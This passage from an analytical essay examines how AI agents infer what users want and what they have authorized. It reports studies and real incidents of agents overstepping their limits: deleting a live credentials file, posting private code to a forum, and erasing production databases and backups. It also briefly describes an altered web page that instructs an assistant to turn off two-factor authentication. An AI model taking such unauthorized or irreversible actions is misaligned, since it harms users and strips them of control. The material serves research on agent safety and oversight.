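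Pu and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by changing only what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. One version said that the user was waiting to answer questions and that the agent should not guess. Another said that the user was very busy, and that the agent should make reasonable assumptions about minor details. Over 300 attempts at the tool tasks, the results were:

| What the agent knew about the user | Questions asked | Task requirements met |
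|---|---|---|
| Very busy | 124 | 56.0% |
| Nothing | 186 | 62.6% |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 64.9% |

Asking more questions produced better results, but with diminishing returns. The 62 extra questions between the first two rows came with a gain of 6.6 percentage points, and the next 80 with a gain of 2.3.

How much asking helped also depended on what was missing. When the agent lacked a constraint, such as a threshold or a time limit, the five models solved 31–37% of tasks without asking and 29–45 percentage points more when they could ask. When it lacked background knowledge, they solved 75–92% without asking, and being able to ask made little difference for most of them. There were only about a dozen tasks of the second kind, but the pattern makes sense, because an agent can often work out what company jargon means from the files around it but may not be able to learn from them how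 much someone is willing to spend.

When *PersonaCUABench* required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its success on action requests that were already complete fell from 58% to 47%, because the simulated user replied with new constraints that weren't part of the task. On the reworded requests, the required question made no significant difference. Most failures on those requests had little to do with missing information. In 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent had acted on what the user said and still got something wrong.

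None of these comparisons measured how often people notice a stated assumption and correct it.

### Deleted details and ideal users

Most of these tests make a request vague by deleting details from a complete one. The result can look realistic. When Wen and colleagues paired their vague questions with ones people had written, GPT-4o picked out the machine-written version only 54–58% of the time. But whoever wrote the complete question knew the deleted detail, whereas people like the gardener with curling tomato leaves omit details because they don't know them.

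Deleting a detail can also produce a different request that is clear. "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", and an agent that returns every user has followed the instruction. Pu and colleagues screened out such cases. They also found that replacing a detail with vague words such as "the file" could be harder for agents than deleting it, because the agent was more likely to make a confident wrong assumption. People often use such vague words, so tests that only delete details may make gaps too easy to notice.

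The simulated users are also unusually well informed, unlike a person who answers a question with "I'm not sure, what would you suggest?" In *HiL-Bench*, the user gives the correct missing detail whenever a question addresses a gap, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". In the software study, the user has the complete report.

The simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* had the opposite fault. They added details that weren't in the task in 78% of their answers and contradicted the task in 9%. On one task, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so every run failed. When the agent got the original request instead, it didn't ask and it succeeded.

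Finally, these tests usually accept only one intent as correct. Trinh and colleagues required every gap to have a single right answer, including gaps such as which countries count as the Middle East. Someone who asks for sales in the Middle East might accept a table with or without Turkey, as long as it is clear whether Turkey is included. An agent that chose one option and stated its choice would have served that person well, but it would fail the test if the answer key used the other option.

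## What changes when the system carries out instructions?

If an assistant leaves Turkey out of a table of Middle East sales and says so, the person can ask for another table. A search engine also leaves the decisions to the person, who chooses what to do with the pages it shows. An agent that carries out an instruction makes some of those decisions itself, so it has to know what the person has allowed as well as what they want.

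### Wanting something and authorizing it

"Delete the old reports in this folder" expresses a goal, but it also gives the agent permission to delete some files and limits that permission to old reports in one folder. What a person permits and what they want usually coincide, but they can differ in either direction. Suppose the person wants to free up disk space, and the folder contains these files:

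| | The person would be glad to lose it | The person would want to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction covers it | A 2016 draft that a newer version has replaced | The 2018 template they fill in every month |
| The instruction doesn't cover it | Recordings of meetings, which take up most of the space | This month's report |

The template is the familiar problem of words that allow more than the person meant, but the recordings raise a question of permission. Even if the agent correctly works out that the person needs space and would happily lose the recordings, it shouldn't delete them without asking. The person might agree at once, or might first copy one or check whether a colleague needs them. A search engine seldom has this problem, because it doesn't need the searcher's permission to show one more page.

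Horvitz's rule for when to act has no separate requirement for permission. A developer could give unauthorized actions a low value, but a large enough benefit would still outweigh the lack of permission.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent makes suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. The threads were unimportant and the emails were promotions, so Emily has lost nothing she wanted. But she can no longer assume that asking for suggestions is safe, and her employer may hold her responsible for what the agent does.

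People can't list everything they permit, so an agent has to infer some of it. Someone who asks for a flight booking has presumably agreed to let the agent give the airline their name. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a user study that includes less obvious cases. Participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's goals and 7 went beyond them. For example, the agent read the person's bank activity to help with a trip budget and called the airport without being asked.

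The day's tasks required some spending, some sending of information and some deleting, but each category also included overreach. Blanket permission for any of the three would therefore have allowed some overreach, and a blanket ban would have blocked something the tasks required.

### How often agents go too far

To measure this, Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into 286 tasks. Each task specifies separately what counts as finishing the job and which actions the user hasn't authorized. In one, the user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and lets it consult a forum. The agent posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account, which the user hasn't authorized, then finishes the job by reporting the correct fix.

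The researchers ran four models in three kinds of agent software, each at two levels of reasoning effort. The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3. It was similar whether the unauthorized action caused direct harm (17.9%) or not (20.8%), so a test that counted only harmful results would miss many of these cases. The researchers built the tasks around situations likely to lead an agent to overstep, so these aren't everyday rates.

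Agents exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of runs where they didn't. Judging by the figures, agents consulted the user in only about a third of runs. Asking may have helped, since the simulated user refused any unauthorized action the agent proposed. But agents may also have asked more often on tasks where the limits were easier to see.

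An agent can also overstep by settling on one reading of a vague request without good reason. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) treats this as a separate type of error from choosing the wrong tool or entering the wrong details. In its example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays the user's overdue tickets. The user might have wanted to pay the tickets, to refuse, or just to know about them.

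She and her colleagues wrote a program that checks, before an agent takes each action, whether the tool suits the task, whether the details come from the request or earlier results, and whether the context supports only this reading of the request. If an agent proposed deleting every report from before 2020, the program should stop it unless something in the request or the folder pointed to that year.

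The researchers compared their program with simply asking a language model whether each action matched the user's request. The program reduced the error rate on actions that didn't match from 44.3% to 2.1% on one set of tests, and from 32.4% to 18.7% on another. It also interrupted fewer successful runs in the second set, though still 13.0% of them.

### Mistakes that spread or can't be undone

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four coding agents to tidy up a folder of five files. Two files were junk, and a third, called ".env.old", looked like junk but held the only copy of the login details for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted it.

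The paper also cites two real incidents. In 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task. In 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor erased a live database at PocketOS, along with a backup stored on the same volume. The second case shows that an action can be harder to undo than it looks, so an agent should check that a backup would survive the action before relying on it.

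A mistake can also lead to others. Suppose an agent deletes the final 2019 report and then, in the same job, makes a chart of sales over ten years. It finds no 2019 report in the folder, takes that year's figure from an early draft stored elsewhere, and emails the chart to the sales team. The person later notices the missing report and restores it from the bin, but the chart is still wrong and the team has already read it.

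Each later step looks reasonable given the one before. The agent had only one source for 2019 when it made the chart, so it had no conflicting figure to make it hesitate. Someone who gets a bad list of search results can start again with a new query, because searching doesn't alter the pages. In this case, they would have to find everything the agent had made from the wrong figure. An agent can limit the damage by leaving deletions until the end of a job, when no later step depends on them.

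### Requests that nobody else has typed

Search engines learn what people mean by a query partly because so many people type the same one. Clough and colleagues calculated click entropy only for queries that people had typed at least 50 times, and Alexa replaced a failed request only if enough customers had made the same change themselves.

Long prompts are repeated much less often. A request that settles ten either-or details has 1,024 possible versions, and many prompts also contain a pasted letter or spreadsheet that no other user has. Even when the words are common, their meaning may depend on something unique. Ten thousand people could type "delete the old reports in this folder", but each would have a different folder, so their corrections wouldn't show an agent which files to keep in any one of them.

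A developer could group similar requests instead of identical ones, which might teach an agent useful habits, such as listing files before deleting them or looking out for templates. But this might also group "delete the old reports" with "delete the old reports except the ones we sent the auditors". The wording overlaps, but an agent that treats the two requests alike could delete reports the user wanted to keep.

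Even a lot of data would show only what most people want when they use certain words, not whether a particular person had authorized an agent to delete their recordings.

### Whose instructions count?

In search, the person typing is usually the one whose intent matters, but an agent may receive instructions from several people. Suppose a company sets up an agent with a rule against deleting reports less than ten years old. An employee asks it to delete the old reports, and the folder contains a note: "Please keep the 2019 report for the auditors."

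Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for such conflicts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It ranks Anthropic's instructions first, then those of operators (the businesses and developers that build products with Claude), then those of users, though not as a strict hierarchy. OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), has a similar order. Under both, the company's rule limits what the employee can have the agent delete.

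Neither company wants its models to obey an instruction just because it appears in a document. Anthropic tells Claude to treat such instructions as information. The agent therefore doesn't have to obey the note against the deletion, but the note is good evidence that someone needs the 2019 report, and a sensible agent would mention the note to the employee.

A system that ranks instructions must still work out what each one means. In an example from the constitution, an airline tells Claude not to discuss current weather with customers. The rule makes sense, though it looks odd at first, because customers might take a remark about the weather as official advice on flight delays. Claude should follow the rule and tell customers who ask that it can't discuss the weather. Customers usually can't see the airline's instructions, so without that explanation they might think Claude had misunderstood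 the question.

A user can also authorize an assistant to follow the instructions in a document. OpenAI describes a user who tells an assistant to follow the security instructions on a company web page, which an attacker has altered to include turning off two-factor authentication. The user presumably did not authorize that step, and OpenAI wants the assistant to ask for confirmation before taking it.

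In Zhang and colleagues' tests, however, agents exceeded their authorization more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious ones (17.6%), so attackers' instructions may not be the biggest cause of overreach.

Agents that direct other agents complicate the ranking further. Under Anthropic's rules, the directing agent counts as the operator or user for the agents below it. In the earlier example, where the first agent turns "old" into "created before 2020", the second agent receives that date as an instruction from a source it should normally trust. OpenAI's 2025 rules require every agent in the chain to work within the limits the user agreed to. That stops the second agent from gaining extra permissions, but it doesn't correct the date.

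### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Both companies want their models to look beyond the literal words, but they differ in how they limit this. The OpenAI column below describes the October 2025 version of its Model Spec:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Literal wording | Interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally | Consider the intent and context as well as the wording |
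| Underlying goals | Use them to work out what would help, without assuming too much about what the person "really" wants | Help with long-term goals, but don't act on them in ways the instructions neither state nor logically require |
| Unstated standards | Follow standards the person may not think to mention, such as keeping to their programming language | Consider plausible implicit preferences, and generally assume those of an average, reasonable person |
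| Unclear requests | Ask if the ambiguity is genuine | Give a robust answer or a safe guess, with assumptions or questions as appropriate, and avoid irreversible harm when acting |

Anthropic illustrates the idea of an underlying goal with a user who asks Claude to fix one bug. The user probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but "not necessarily fix" them. An agent that took the same approach to the old reports would mention the recordings and leave them alone.

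The word "necessarily" leaves Claude some room for judgment. OpenAI's 2025 rules are stricter and require an assistant to stay within an agreed scope, which covers what it may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop and ask. It needs approval to go further, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest.

OpenAI illustrates this with a user who asks for a business trip to London and tells the assistant to book everything. The assistant first lists what it plans to book, along with a $4,000 budget that the user never mentioned. The budget is a guess about what the user would accept, but if the user says yes, they have authorized it.

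In another example, a user asks an assistant to delete old promotional emails from the last six months and unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read. OpenAI's preferred reply offers to archive the emails instead and to list the newsletters before unsubscribing. The list makes sense because the assistant has to guess which newsletters the user reads. Offering to archive the emails is harder to justify because the user clearly asked to delete them, though archiving does protect against losing emails selected by mistake. OpenAI also warns that too many confirmation requests can train people to approve everything automatically.

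OpenAI published a reorganized version of its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

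*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the new spec that warn against two extremes. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in situations the user didn't foresee, while one that privately decides what the user "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Likewise, an agent that correctly predicts someone would agree to lose their recordings still doesn't have their agreement.

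The new version also lets users explicitly override the rules on controlling side effects, which OpenAI had previously said users couldn't change. Someone who wants the promotional emails gone could presumably tell the assistant to delete them permanently without checking. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports that Claude Opus predicted it would make no practical difference.

He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

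### Will better models infer the limits?

Better models may not eliminate this problem, but they may reduce it, because a model that can infer what someone wants may also be able to infer what they haven't allowed. Emily asked for suggestions, so an agent that understood her request would have known not to delete anything. In Qu and colleagues' tests, switching models within the same agent software changed the rate of overreach by up to 15.9 percentage points.

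More reasoning doesn't seem to be enough to keep agents within their authorization. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents exceeded it in 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. A more capable model might still do better than an existing model that reasons for longer.

For now, telling an agent its limits seems to work better than relying on it to infer them. Qu and colleagues ran matching versions of the same tasks with and without a statement of what the user had authorized. The coding agent Claude Code never overstepped with the statement, but did so in 17.1% of cases without it (probably 13 of 76, inferred from the significance test). The researchers see such statements as a problem for tests of whether agents can infer limits, because the agent only has to follow the text, but the result is encouraging for users.

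The agent software matters at least as much as the model. Overreach ranged from 0.2% to 4.5% in a program that asks before continuing, and from 5.4% to 27.7% in three programs that are more permissive. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, it ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the software.

Written limits have gaps because people forget things. Someone who has forgotten the 2018 template won't tell the agent to keep it. A better model might detect that the person opens the template every month and keep it, which would prevent a mistake without taking any decision away from them.

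The recordings are harder because the person may not have decided what to do with them. If so, even a very capable model has no decision to infer. It can predict what the person would choose, but they may still want to choose for themselves, especially if the recordings also matter to colleagues.

People can also hand over such decisions. If someone says, "Delete whatever you think I won't need", they have authorized the agent to act on its guesses, and a model that guesses better will serve them better. People may give broader permission as they see agents make good choices. Someone who has approved every deletion an agent proposed for six months might reasonably tell it to stop showing them the list of files first.
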